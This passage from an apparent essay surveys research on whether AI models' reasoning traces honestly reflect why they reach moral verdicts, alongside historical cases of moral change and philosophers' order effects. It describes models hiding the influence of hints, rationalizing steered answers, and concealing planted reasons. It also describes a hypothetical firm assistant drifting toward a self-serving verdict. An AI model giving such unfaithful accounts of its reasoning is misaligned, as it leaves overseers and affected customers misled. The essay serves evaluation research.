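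A probe that used only activations from before the trace began did about as well as GPT-5-nano did with the full text. A probe applied at the end of the trace did better than GPT-5-nano, though only slightly for one of the three models. The pre-trace probes could also separate motivated answers from the other two kinds combined. Given one motivated answer and one other answer, they ranked the pair correctly 65% to 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

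Another probe predicted which option the hint had favoured. For one model and one set of questions, its accuracy was 99% at the start of the trace, fell in the middle to near the 25% expected from guessing, and rose to 95% near the end. The model seems to have returned to the hint shortly before answering. But hints were also easy to recover when the model had not followed them, so finding a hint in the activations doesn't prove that it determined the answer.

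Random variation probably explains few of the motivated answers, because the models rarely switched to an option that the hint didn't favour. The comparison with GPT-5-nano is less conclusive, since a stronger model might have detected more.

The bigger limitation here is that the questions concerned facts, algebra and common sense, where an expert's hint can be real evidence. For example, a model might assign option A a 40% chance of being correct and option B 30%, and then learn that an expert picked B. If the expert is right 80% of the time and their mistakes fall evenly on the other three options, the model's confidence in B should rise to about 84%. The model should then switch to B, and the only fault in its trace would be not mentioning the expert's hint.

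A moral version of the experiment should therefore use a hint that is irrelevant to the verdict. A lawyer's opinion that the firm need not report the overcharge is some evidence about its legal duties. It would be much more suspicious if the model changed its verdict after the owner remarked that old invoices are a headache, because that remark is no evidence of what the firm owes.

### Giving the trace to a judge

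An evaluator without access to a model's activations can ask another model to read the trace. Howe and Carroll had a judge model score reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the researchers also rated 50 examples, and the human and model scores were within one point in 46 of them. When scores of 1 and 2 were grouped against scores of 3 to 5, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement.

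This is good agreement, but it doesn't show that either reader found the cause of the answer. The human and the judge read the same text, so both would miss an influence that doesn't show in the text. Plausible reasoning can also mislead a weaker judge into approving a conclusion it would otherwise reject.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had their judge look for a more specific sign, which they call early commitment. The judge ignores the model's summary of the story, divides the remaining analysis into thirds, and checks whether the model leans towards a verdict in the first third, before it has examined the other side. The rule is clear, but when a verdict changes, it can direct the judge to the wrong part of the trace. In both traces at the printer firm, the assistant commits early to "must tell", which is the inconvenient verdict. It would be better for the judge to check what the assistant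 had examined by the time "need not tell" first appeared.

The judge's explanation of its score also needs checking. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) altered the labels attached to material that judge models were evaluating and found that the judges' explanations were often rationalizations. The experiment covered only summarization, but an evaluator should probably still test a judge on cases with a known cause before relying on its score, and give its explanation less weight than the score.

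### When the reasons change and the verdict doesn't

Test A is whether someone would have stayed about as confident without their stated reasons. One possible sign that a model would have is that its verdict stays the same while its reasons change.

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models 100 moral scenarios. Each model answered each scenario three times with its reasoning setting off or at its minimum, and three times with it on. Each answer included a verdict and the ethical framework behind it, such as utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effects on welfare, or deontology, which judges them by duties and rules. Madur then compared the most common answers in the two settings. The last column gives the average length of the reasoning with the setting on, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

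| Model | Verdict changed | Framework changed | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% | 532 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% | 912 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 15% | 2,639 |

Every model changed its framework more often than its verdict. Different theories often support the same verdict, so replacing duty with welfare while keeping the verdict doesn't necessarily mean that a model wasn't relying on duty. The firm's duty to return money that isn't its own and the customer's interest in having it are both reasons to tell her, so an honest reasoner could mention either.

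Some of the changes are also noise. Within a single setting, the three answers named different frameworks on 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios and gave different verdicts on up to 7. If a model wavers between two answers, two majority votes will differ at most about two-thirds as often as three answers disagree. Chance alone could therefore produce up to about 15 framework changes and 5 verdict changes per 100 scenarios. DeepSeek and Qwen changed their verdicts more often than that, but with only 100 scenarios, their true rates could be several points lower.

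The models also reasoned at very different lengths. Claude averaged 33 tokens, a sentence or two, so its 1% is weak evidence of what longer reflection would do. The frameworks are also only the models' own labels. Madur counted words typical of each framework in the reasoning that the companies made available. For three models, the most common vocabulary matched the label at least 90% of the time. For Claude the match was 24%, but only 25 of its 286 traces contained any such words.

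A closer approximation to Test A would remove one stated reason at a time and check each time whether the model kept its verdict but gave a new reason for it.

Models also often change framework within a single trace. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had three models reason about moral questions in four steps, and a scoring model divided 100 points among five ethical theories at each step. The leading theory changed in 55% to 58% of transitions from one step to the next, and only 16% to 18% of traces kept the same one throughout. An evaluator who treated every change as rationalization would therefore find it in more than 80% of traces.

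That measure exaggerates how unsettled the reasoning was. The leading theory typically received about 35 of the 100 points, so a small shift could change the leader. The models were also instructed to consider multiple perspectives in the third step. It is unclear how many of the changes were justified. An automated score that combined whether each change was justified with the scorer's confidence averaged about 0.19 out of 1, but human annotators endorsed the changes they checked in 94% of 90 judgments.

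Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, describes a result that may explain why a model's reasons and verdicts don't always match. In the activations of three small models, Shi found one pattern that tracked whether a question appealed to a rule or to outcomes, and another that tracked whether the judgment permitted or forbade the act. The two were almost uncorrelated, so either could in principle change without the other. But strengthening the first pattern also shifted the models' judgments, so the two weren't fully independent.

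Shi varied the wording of the question, which is quite different from the reasons a model relies on. On newly worded questions, a probe for the first pattern identified the framing only 59% of the time, compared with 75% for a simple keyword search.

A justification can also be too general to explain any verdict. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* classified models' answers to six classic dilemmas by Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. About 86% of the answers fell into the top two stages, and each model used much the same moral language for every dilemma. If an assistant appeals to dignity and fairness whatever it decides, those appeals can't explain why it chose one verdict over another.

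Some of the 13 models also gave high-minded justifications for choices that the scoring associated with lower stages. This is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it sounds, because people can choose the same act for reasons at several of Kohlberg's stages.

### Reasons given after the decision

The reasons a model gives can depend on whether it has already decided. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave models 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed and it can save only one of two groups. The models reasoned before deciding in one condition and explained their decision afterwards in the other. A judge model classified their reasons as concerned with outcomes, such as the number of lives saved, or with moral rules, such as treating everyone equally.

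| | Reasons first | Decision first |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reasons about outcomes | 53% | 62% |
| Chose the larger group, when sizes differed | 79% | 64% |

When the models explained their choices after deciding, they talked more about outcomes but chose the larger group less often. Both can be true because the outcome category includes reasons like a person's future contribution to society, which could favour one doctor over five criminals. The order affected the decisions as well as the explanations, so the reasons given after deciding can't simply be a different description of the same choices.

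Samway and colleagues also found that, across models, the kinds of reasons a model gave were a much better predictor of how often it saved the larger group when the reasons came before the decision rather than after it. They suggest that models that decide immediately rely on associations learned in training, then build a justification. The correlations don't establish this, but they are some evidence that a trace written before the decision is more informative than an explanation requested after it.

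An experiment with edited traces supports the same preference more directly. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three reasoning models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Without interference, the expected item, in this case Einstein, appeared more than 99% of the time. The researchers then planted a thought at the start of the trace telling the model to leave the item out. The thought gave either a plausible reason, such as that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name, or a hostile one, that Einstein was human and the model hated humans. Afterwards, the researchers asked the models why the item was missing.

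| Model | Item still listed: plausible reason | Item still listed: hostile reason | Admitted plausible reason | Admitted hostile reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44% | 26% | 35% | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7% | 8% | 71% | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 8% | 14% | 1% |

The thoughts planted in the traces clearly changed the models' answers. But the models usually gave another explanation for the omission, such as a preference for a diversity of fields. All three disclosed the plausible reason more often than the hostile one. If moral explanations follow this pattern, the owner of the printer firm would be least likely to hear about an influence when it was hard to defend.

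The pattern might not carry over to moral verdicts, because the planted text was closer to an order than to a consideration the model had weighed, and nothing moral depended on the lists. Hao and colleagues also counted an admission only if the model gave the planted reason and connected it to its own decision. Even so, asking the model afterwards why it changed its verdict seems a poor substitute for reading the reasoning it wrote at the time.

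### When does the verdict form?

On simple moral questions, some models have effectively settled on an answer before they write any reasons. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five small models on four kinds of question, including whether everyday conduct is acceptable. They trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations just before the reasoning began. Given one case where the model would answer "yes" and one where it would answer "no", the probes ranked the two correctly more than 99% of the time on the conduct questions, compared with 69% to 88% on logic puzzles.

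Reasoning changed the models' accuracy on the conduct questions by less than three percentage points, so they could probably answer these questions without it. An early verdict on such a question may be a sound intuition, in which case explaining it isn't rationalizing.

Cox and colleagues got a more worrying result when they pushed the models' activations towards the opposite answer while the models wrote. The models often switched answers, and some of their traces contained invented premises to support the new one. In a question about sports, one model wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Other traces gave true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. The researchers knew that the cause of the new answer had no bearing on whether it was true, but the models still produced reasons for that answer.

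However, the push continued until the answer was complete, so it may have changed some answers directly rather than through the reasoning. It also had little effect on the one reasoning model tested.

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) did get such effects in reasoning models that were deciding whether to call an outside tool. Probes could often predict the decision before the trace began. Steering the activations reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the traces often rationalized the reversal. Deciding whether to call a tool is closer to the printer firm's situation, where the assistant's verdict determines whether it sends a message.

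But visible reconsideration usually reflects real uncertainty. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used probes to track the answers of two large reasoning models through their traces. On easy factual questions, the probes could detect the final answer long before the text revealed it, while on difficult science questions the answer formed as the reasoning went on. Backtracking and sudden realizations appeared almost exclusively in traces where the probes also found a large shift in confidence. The shifts didn't consistently happen at the same point as the words, though, so "but wait" is better evidence that the model was unsure than of what changed its answer.

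*Why2Speak* (2026) describes a model whose decision on whether to intervene became readable only near the end of its reasoning. When the model answered without reasoning, the decision was readable from the start.

To apply these methods to changed moral verdicts, an evaluator could train a probe to predict the printer firm assistant's final verdict and run it after every sentence of the trace. In the first trace, the probe should predict "must tell" until the assistant finds the April credit. In the second, if the probe already predicted "need not tell" while the trace still read "must tell", the written change of mind would be misleading. If the prediction instead moved a little with each excuse, the excuses probably helped to produce the verdict. The trace would then be roughly faithful, though the assistant could still have chosen those excuses because they served the firm's interest.

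In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) give reasons to doubt that it will be easy to look inside the model and see whether it was considering what the firm owes or what suits the firm, though doing so would be more convenient. They studied 14 models using pairs of short phrases that differed morally, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, or by another standard, such as prudence or etiquette. They measured the effect of attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier words to later ones.

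When the prompt included the word "morally", the attention heads that influenced moral judgments had the same share of the total effect on other kinds of judgment. Without the word, their share was about 10% smaller for moral judgments than for the others. Judgments about what is right and what is prudent therefore use much the same internal mechanisms. Many of the internal features that had seemed specifically moral were mostly responding to the word "morally".

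The models carried information about which standard applied. When asked what kind of matter a phrase concerned, they favoured the same standard as human annotators 81% to 92% of the time. Removing that information from one layer weakened moral verdicts by only 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models tested this way. A probe might therefore detect that a model has recognized a moral question even when that recognition has little effect on its verdict.

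## What can past moral change through argument teach?

To test criteria for legitimate reconsideration, evaluators need cases in which they know who reasoned well. They rarely know this when a model changes its verdict, but they do in a few historical cases. Almost everyone now accepts that slavery was wrong, so a useful criterion should favour the reasoning that turned people against it over the reasoning that defended it.

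### Slavery, famine and factory farms

Moral and political philosophers mostly took slavery for granted until the 18th century. The Open University describes how John Woolman and his fellow Quakers then developed an organised and principled critique of it. Woolman, a tailor from New Jersey, spent years visiting Quakers who owned slaves and arguing with them in their homes. In 1776 the Quakers' governing body in Philadelphia told local congregations to expel members who refused to free their slaves.

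When campaigners founded an abolition society in 1787, most of the British public still regarded the slave trade as a necessary evil. Tam describes how this changed in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*. The campaigners published testimony about the slave ships and plantations, held public meetings and organised petitions. Olaudah Equiano, a former slave, published an autobiography in 1789 that went through nine editions in his lifetime, according to Seen & Unseen. Parliament banned the trade in 1807.

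A more recent and less settled change followed the work of the philosopher Peter Singer. In 1972 he argued that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a child from drowning in a shallow pond should also give up luxuries to save a child dying of hunger far away. His book *Animal Liberation* (1975) argued that an animal's suffering matters as much as a similar amount of human suffering. The primatologist Jane Goodall says she became a vegetarian after reading it. Many people now accept that factory farming and distant poverty raise serious moral questions, but they disagree about how much they have to give up.

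### Slavery as "a positive good"

Many American slaveholders of Thomas Jefferson's generation called slavery an evil that they couldn't safely end. By 1837, when cotton had made it far more profitable, Senator John C. Calhoun was calling it "a positive good". Proslavery writers claimed that slaves lived better than free workers in the North, because owners would look after their slaves in a recession while employers would dismiss their workers.

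In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), the philosopher answers the claim that slaves were content by pointing out that slaves kept escaping to the North, while free workers did not go south to become slaves. In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a Louisiana doctor who defended slavery, attributed the escapes to a mental illness he named drapetomania. Anyone who accepted his diagnosis could treat every escape as a symptom and go on believing that slaves were content.

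Eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children, had more scientific prestige. In 1927 the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilize Carrie Buck, a young woman the state had labelled feeble-minded. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes argued from consistency that since the state could already compel vaccination and call on its best citizens to die in war, it could demand this "lesser" sacrifice too. Harry Laughlin, an expert for the state, had assessed Buck's family without meeting them, and Buck's lawyer called no witnesses.

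The reasoning also depended on bad genetics. Suppose feeble-mindedness had come from a single recessive gene, which affects only people who inherit two copies. If the gene's frequency is q, the share of people affected is q². Even if none of them had children, the frequency after n generations would still be:

q / (1 + nq)

If 1 person in 100 is affected, q is 0.1, and reducing the share of people affected to 1 in 1,000 would take about 22 generations, because most copies of the gene are in people who show no sign of it. The geneticist Reginald Punnett published calculations like this in 1917, ten years before the Buck decision. American states went on to sterilize tens of thousands of people.

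### Scoring the cases

| Case | Cost to those who changed their view | Exposure to those affected | Reliance on agreed facts | Survival under criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn against slavery | High for Quaker owners, low for most petitioners | Some, through former slaves' testimony | Moderate: the trade was public, but conditions were in dispute | Strong |
| Concern for animals and the distant poor | Moderate: food and money | Little direct contact | Strong on suffering, weaker on which aid works | Good, though its demands remain in dispute |
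| Proslavery writing | None: it protected owners' wealth | Daily contact, but slaves couldn't safely object | Weak | Poor: it needed new excuses |
| Eugenics | Little: others underwent the surgery | Some contact in institutions, but patients had little say | Weak | Poor, though the laws lasted for decades |

Whether a moral view demands personal sacrifice from those who adopt it separates these cases fairly well, but it is not enough by itself, because Himmler also presented mass murder as a painful duty. Exposure to the people affected is a worse test. Slaveholders saw slaves every day, but slaves could not contradict them without risking a beating. A model has the same problem if it has read thousands of customer complaints but closes a customer's account before that customer can reply.

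An evaluator judging whether a view survives criticism should also look at what its defenders had to add to keep it. Defenders of slavery kept their beliefs, but they had to add claims like Cartwright's, which had little support apart from the need to explain the escapes away.

### What changed people's minds?

Anderson doubts that powerful people can correct a convenient moral belief just by thinking harder. One of her examples is the French philosopher Condorcet, who opposed slavery but wanted to end it over decades. He also supported women's rights, but wanted those granted immediately. Anderson takes the difference as a sign of bias.

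The comparison doesn't isolate a single feature, because Condorcet expected immediate emancipation to cause revenge killings and economic collapse, and he had no such fears about votes for women. But he had largely imagined those consequences. Tam points out that he even imagined that masters who had raped and murdered slaves could teach the people they still enslaved to use freedom responsibly.

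Anderson's remedy is contention, which includes protests, boycotts, escapes and other resistance that makes it hard for the powerful to carry on as usual. The case of John Newton supports her. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he was a devout Christian who traded in slaves without scruples. He came to look back on it with horror only after a movement had begun to challenge the trade. On Anderson's view, the printer firm's assistant is in much the same position as Condorcet when it guesses that a message would confuse the customer. The assistant could refine its guess by reasoning further, but the customer's reply would be better evidence.

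Tam objects that slaves in the colonies took no direct or equal part in the British campaign, whose founders and petitioners were mostly white Britons. Equiano's role weakens this objection but doesn't remove it. Animals are a harder case for Anderson, since they can't organise or give testimony, yet concern for them has spread. Contention therefore can't be necessary for every moral improvement, though it may be the best corrective when the people affected can speak.

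Kwame Anthony Appiah attributes moral change mainly to honour. As The New York Review of Books summarizes his argument, people had long condemned slavery, duelling and footbinding, but behaviour changed only when codes of honour did. Tam likewise thinks that British campaigners succeeded by making the slave trade a national disgrace. Honour is a better explanation of why people act on a moral view than of why the view is right, since it had also kept duelling alive. If the prospect of an audience's disapproval changed a model's verdict, the new verdict might be better, but the approval of others would still have distorted the reasoning.

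Philip Kitcher thinks moral inquiry should include everyone affected, use the best available information and look for an answer that all of them can live with. A model reasoning alone could imagine the people affected, as Condorcet imagined the slaves in his argument, and write speeches for the customer, the owner and the next customer. But a bias towards the owner could weaken the speech it writes for the customer. Kitcher's proposal therefore gives evaluators a reason to collect objections from real customers and check whether the model had thought of them.

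Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that people extend moral concern to outsiders more readily when they are safe from violence and disease, and become more hostile when they feel threatened. A model's working conditions can matter too. Anthropic's research model stopped looking for its lost target once it was allowed to abandon a broken task, which suggests that removing pressure can help more than another round of reflection.

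*Structural Transformation and Value Change* uses data on anti-slavery petitions to make a related argument about Britain, that industrialization gave power to groups with different values and little economic interest in slavery. This resembles Test B on the scale of a country. People without the slaveholders' interest looked at the same institution and found the excuses for it inadequate. It is weaker evidence than a controlled test because these groups also differed from slaveholders in religion and politics.

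Each of these accounts leaves some role for argument. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, distinguish direct from indirect effects. Moral reasoning causes progress directly if it changes the minds of many people, and indirectly if it persuades a few whose views then spread through law, prestige or conformity. The Quaker case seems to involve both. Woolman persuaded some slaveholders, but others freed their slaves when the alternative was expulsion, so more complied than were convinced by his arguments.

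Rehren and Blunden conclude that nobody yet has good evidence for the direct effect. They examine one theory whose proponents cite experiments on trolley cases. People who first judge whether to push a man to his death tend to give a similar answer about diverting a trolley, which the proponents take as a sign that people are trying to be consistent. Rehren and Blunden reply that the experiments didn't test this explanation, that psychologists have offered others, and that trolley cases may reveal little about how people come to accept equality.

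### A class on eating meat

Experiments can isolate the effect of an argument better than history can. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) divided 1,332 students at the University of California, Riverside into two groups. One group read a short article against eating meat, discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch a film about factory farms. The other studied charitable giving. The researchers then compared the two groups' receipts from campus restaurants. Schwitzgebel had predicted no detectable change in what students bought, while Cokelet and Singer had predicted that students would buy less meat.

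They repeated the study in 2019 and reported it in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023). This time every student in the classes studied meat ethics, about half watched the film in class, and the comparison group came from outside the classes. The figures below are for purchases of at least $4.99, which were more likely to be full meals.

| Group | Purchases with meat before | Purchases with meat after |
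|---|---|---|
| 2017, meat ethics | 52% | 45% |
| 2017, charity ethics | 52% | 52% |
| 2019, meat ethics with film | 51% | 37% |
| 2019, meat ethics without film | 50% | 47% |
| 2019, comparison group | 52% | 53% |

Giving up meat is inconvenient for most students, so a drift towards the convenient verdict can't explain the fall in meat purchases. All the teachers of the meat sections in 2017 were vegetarians, but most in 2019 were not. Purchases fell by similar amounts whether or not the teacher ate meat, which suggests that students weren't just trying to please the teacher. Opinions depended more on the teacher, with students agreeing more strongly with the case against meat if their teacher said they were vegetarian than if their teacher said they weren't.

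It is less clear how much of the effect came from the argument. In 2019, the share of students who called eating factory-farmed meat unethical rose by similar amounts with and without the film. Counting purchases of every size, meat fell from 30% to 21% of purchases with the film and from 30% to 25% without it. The four-point gap between these declines is weak evidence that the film affected behaviour more than opinion, because chance alone would typically produce a gap of about three points. Only 113 of the students in the 2019 classes had usable receipts.

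The change may not last, either. In an experiment at Occidental College, Jalil and colleagues taught students about meat's effects on climate and health. The students' meat purchases fell by about four percentage points, then returned to roughly the old level by the end of the academic year.

These studies show that teaching can move people towards an inconvenient conclusion, but not that it moves them towards true conclusions, because the assigned reading argued for only one side. A skilled teacher who assigned a proslavery essay in 1850 might also have changed some students' minds.

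### When reasons change little

In *Reasons probably won't change your mind* (2018), Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues gave people moral dilemmas and then reasons for one or both options. Most people kept their first decision, and that decision predicted their final one far better than the reasons did.

Stanley, Henne and colleagues (2019), in *Resistance to Position Change, Motivated Reasoning, and Polarization*, found the same with 3,001 people and five public issues, including animal testing and drone strikes. Of the 1,000 people who read eight reasons for each side, only 85 changed position. The other 915 rated their own side's reasons an average of about 1.8 points higher than the other side's on a nine-point scale. Even people who said they had chosen without any reason in mind rated their own side's reasons higher.

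The preference among people who had started without reasons is good evidence of bias, because earlier deliberation can't easily explain it. The low rate of change is weaker evidence, because someone who reads eight reasons on each side may have no good grounds for switching, and may have started on the better side. People also changed their views more on an unfamiliar issue, the gold standard, which ties a currency's value to gold. Support for it fell from 51% to 41% among those who read only reasons against their first choice.

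Arguments can therefore change some people's views, but a change of view may have another cause. Rehren (2020) found that the reasons people had considered didn't easily explain changes in their moral judgments over time.

### A biased record

People who oppose slavery chose abolition as an example of moral progress, so using it to prove that their own way of reasoning works risks circularity. In a lecture abstract published by Ohio State University (2013), Anderson asks how we can know that abolition was moral learning without assuming that our present beliefs are correct. She proposes examining how people reached the new view. Medical researchers trust a trial more when neither doctors nor patients know who received the drug, because this reduces wishful thinking. Similarly, a moral view deserves more trust if people reached it in conditions that counteract the bias of the powerful.

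Another problem is that failed moral arguments are often forgotten, so a trait shared by good and bad arguments can look like a sign of a good one. Suppose historians remember ten successful moral arguments, and eight of them required sacrifices from the people who accepted them. If 80 of 100 forgotten bad arguments also required sacrifices, then sacrifice doesn't help distinguish good arguments from bad ones. Religious and political movements have persuaded many people to make large sacrifices for mistaken causes, and few people now read most of their pamphlets.

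Some sound changes in moral view also served the interests of the people who made them. Northern workers had an economic reason to oppose competition from slave labour. Women who concluded that they should have the vote stood to gain from getting it, and slaves who concluded that slavery was wrong stood to gain from abolition. These cases support Rechnitzer and Schmidt's view that having a personal stake in a judgment is no reason to exclude it from the start.

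### An observer in 1780

Imagine someone in London in 1780, before the abolition society or Equiano's book, who wants to know whether the Quakers have reconsidered honestly or talked themselves into a fashionable error. Several criteria would have misled this observer:

- **Stability:** belief in slavery had survived for thousands of years, while organised opposition was new.
- **Coherence:** slavery fitted property law, common readings of the Bible and the views of most respected philosophers.
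- **Exposure:** planters could say that they knew slaves personally, while most of their critics had never seen a plantation.
- **Shock:** a rule that treats a shocking conclusion as a warning would have counted against abolition.

The financial cost of each group's conclusions would have been more helpful to the observer. Quaker slaveholders were giving up valuable property, while planters' arguments always allowed them to keep theirs. The observer would still have needed a reason to think the Quakers were right, since sincere people can make sacrifices for a mistaken belief.

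The best available test of a defense of the Atlantic slave trade was probably to apply it to different victims. North African raiders had enslaved thousands of British sailors over the previous two centuries, and British churches had raised money to ransom them. Few people in London thought the captors had a property right worth respecting. Anyone who defended the trade had to name a relevant difference between a sailor from Devon and a farmer from West Africa.

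The usual answer was that Africans were less intelligent. An observer could have checked that claim against the book of poems that Phillis Wheatley, then a slave in Boston, published in London in 1773. They could also have asked whether lower intelligence would justify slavery even if the claim were true, since nobody was proposing to enslave less intelligent Englishmen.

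## Can rationalization be identified without knowing the right answer?

The planters' arguments are easy to call excuses now because almost everyone rejects their conclusion. Evaluators can't rely on such agreement when a question is disputed. Suppose a cosmetics company asks its AI assistant whether it may test a shampoo on rabbits. The assistant first says that it may, then describes how restrained rabbits behave when they are frightened, and concludes that it may not. Two evaluators may agree that the description changed the verdict but disagree about whether it should have. One thinks the assistant noticed something important, while the other thinks the vividness of the description led it to a sentimental verdict.

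This kind of case suggests an argument that nobody can identify rationalization from a neutral position:

1. A change of verdict is a rationalization only if a distorting factor steered the search for reasons.
2. A distorting factor is one that doesn't bear on whether the verdict is right.
3. Whether something bears on a moral verdict is itself a moral question.
4. People who disagree about the verdict often disagree about that question too.
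5. So anyone who calls the change a rationalization has already taken a side.

If this were always true, calling reasoning "rationalization" would mean little more than that one rejects its conclusion. The weak point is the fourth step, which holds often but not always. The two evaluators disagree about whether an animal's fear matters, but both would object if the verdict depended on the shampoo's name.

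### Why each side sees bias in the other

Thomas Kelly, who defended checking unwelcome arguments more closely, argues in *Bias* (2022) that objectionable bias involves a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. A basketball referee who makes random mistakes is incompetent but not biased, unlike one whose mistakes keep favouring the home team. But a fan who has misunderstood the rules will see a pattern of mistakes in a fair referee's calls.

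What people think about a topic therefore affects whom they consider biased about it. Two managers at the printer firm might disagree about whether the firm must report old overcharges. Each would see the other as getting case after case wrong, always in the same direction, and that looks like a systematic departure. Kelly concludes that in many disagreements, people are rationally required to regard their opponents as biased, even if they know nothing about how those opponents reached their views.

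A review of the book in Public Discourse (2023) gives an example. The reviewer, who opposes abortion, taught a university course on moral issues, and a colleague who supported abortion rights wondered how anyone so committed could cover the subject fairly. When the reviewer asked the colleague whether she would worry equally about a teacher who shared her own view, she said, "But that's different."

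Introspection doesn't help much. Kelly argues that even God could not have made people reliable at detecting their own biases this way. Someone who checks their judgments against their own view of what is correct will usually find that they match. Schwitzgebel and Ellis add that introspection can backfire, since people who look for bias in themselves and find none may become more confident. They also warn that people who are quick to call others rationalizers may be rationalizing their own dismissal of them. Asking a model to review its own trace for excuses has the same weaknesses as introspection.

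Still, people can be systematically wrong without being biased. People who once believed that the sun circles the earth were following the evidence they had. Showing that an opponent is biased and not just mistaken requires looking at how they handled the evidence, which is easier to judge from outside the dispute. Kelly himself thinks that typical biases violate symmetry, the requirement to treat like cases alike. If a referee penalizes one team for a kind of contact and ignores the same contact by the other team, a spectator can see that something is wrong without knowing whether the contact was a foul.

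### Shuffling the order

The best way to exploit this is to randomize something that neither side thinks should matter. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, randomized the order in which philosophers and other people read moral dilemmas. One pair was Push, in which someone stops a runaway boxcar from killing five people by pushing a man in front of it, and Switch, in which someone diverts the boxcar onto a track where it will kill one person.

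At the end, participants said whether they accepted the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good outcome is worse than harming them as a side effect. The doctrine offers a reason to condemn pushing the man while accepting the diversion. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, and Schwitzgebel (2015), in a reply to critics, give these results for philosophers:

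| | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Rated the two acts as equally good or bad | 54% | 73% |
| Endorsed double effect | 62% | 46% |
| Endorsed it when the order of a second pair pulled the same way | 70% | 28% |
| The same, among PhDs with a background in ethics | 62% | 29% |

Most people condemn pushing the man. If they read Push first, they tend to judge flipping the switch similarly bad. If they read Switch first, they tend to accept flipping it but still condemn pushing, so they treat the two cases differently and have a use for a doctrine that explains why.

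A problem is visible even without knowing whether the doctrine is true. Both groups had read the same cases before answering the question about the doctrine, and because the order was random, they otherwise differed only by chance. Either reading Push first led some philosophers to miss a true doctrine, or reading Switch first led some to accept a false one.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, repeated the experiment with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had them in other fields. Order again changed judgments. On a scale where 7 means "extremely morally bad", Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case.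 They took about twice as long as the rest, but order affected them just as much. Philosophers who said they already had stable opinions were no more resistant to the effect. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) reports that later studies have confirmed that order influences philosophers.

The result for the doctrine did not hold up as well. In 2015, 59% of philosophers endorsed it after reading Switch first and 62% after reading it second, a difference that chance could easily produce. Only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to those of 2012, too few for a useful comparison. So there is good evidence that order changes philosophers' judgments about cases, but mixed evidence that they then adopt matching principles, which is the part that looks like rationalization.

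Even the 2012 result doesn't fully establish rationalization. Jeremy Pierce, a reader of Schwitzgebel's post, objected that finding a principle beneath one's judgments is the proper way to do ethics, and it is a step in reflective equilibrium. Schwitzgebel replied that the philosophers seemed to be choosing principles to justify judgments that came from an influence they wouldn't endorse. Both have a point. A philosopher who trusts her two judgments and soberly looks for a principle to explain them is like Dana reasoning about Julio's extra change. The distortion is real, but it happened before she began looking. Randomizing the order reveals an improper influence, but an evaluator needs further evidence to show that it also biased the search for reasons.

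Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood point out that order can be relevant. A smile followed by a frown is different evidence from a frown followed by a smile, and a person may learn something from the first case that applies to the second. Schwitzgebel answers that experts are unlikely to learn much from a brief encounter with such familiar cases. Randomizing the order therefore assumes that experts learn little from the first case, but people on both sides of the moral question can accept that assumption.

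Outside the laboratory, people usually encounter a set of cases in only one order. The philosopher Mike Otsuka has suggested that philosophers' shared judgments about some trolley cases may reflect the order in which Judith Thomson's papers happened to introduce them. When he showed a class the cases in a different order, most of the students who voted rejected diverting the trolley in a case where many moral philosophers accept it. He had no comparison group, so this is only a hint, but it illustrates how a whole profession might share a bias that its members could not detect by comparing their judgments.

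### From a group to one person

A difference between two groups says how many people the order influenced, at least roughly, but not which ones. Suppose that each philosopher would give one fixed answer after each order. Let s be the share who would endorse the doctrine only after reading Switch first, and r the share who would endorse it only after reading Push first. Those who would endorse it either way add equally to both percentages, so:

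s − r = 0.62 − 0.46 = 0.16

Since r can't be negative, s is at least 16%. So of the 62% who endorsed the doctrine after reading Switch first, at least 16/62, or about 26%, would not have endorsed it after the other order. The share could be as high as 87%, because some philosophers may have moved in the opposite direction and partly hidden the effect. When the order of two pairs of cases shifted answers in the same direction, the same calculation gives at least 42/70, or 60%.

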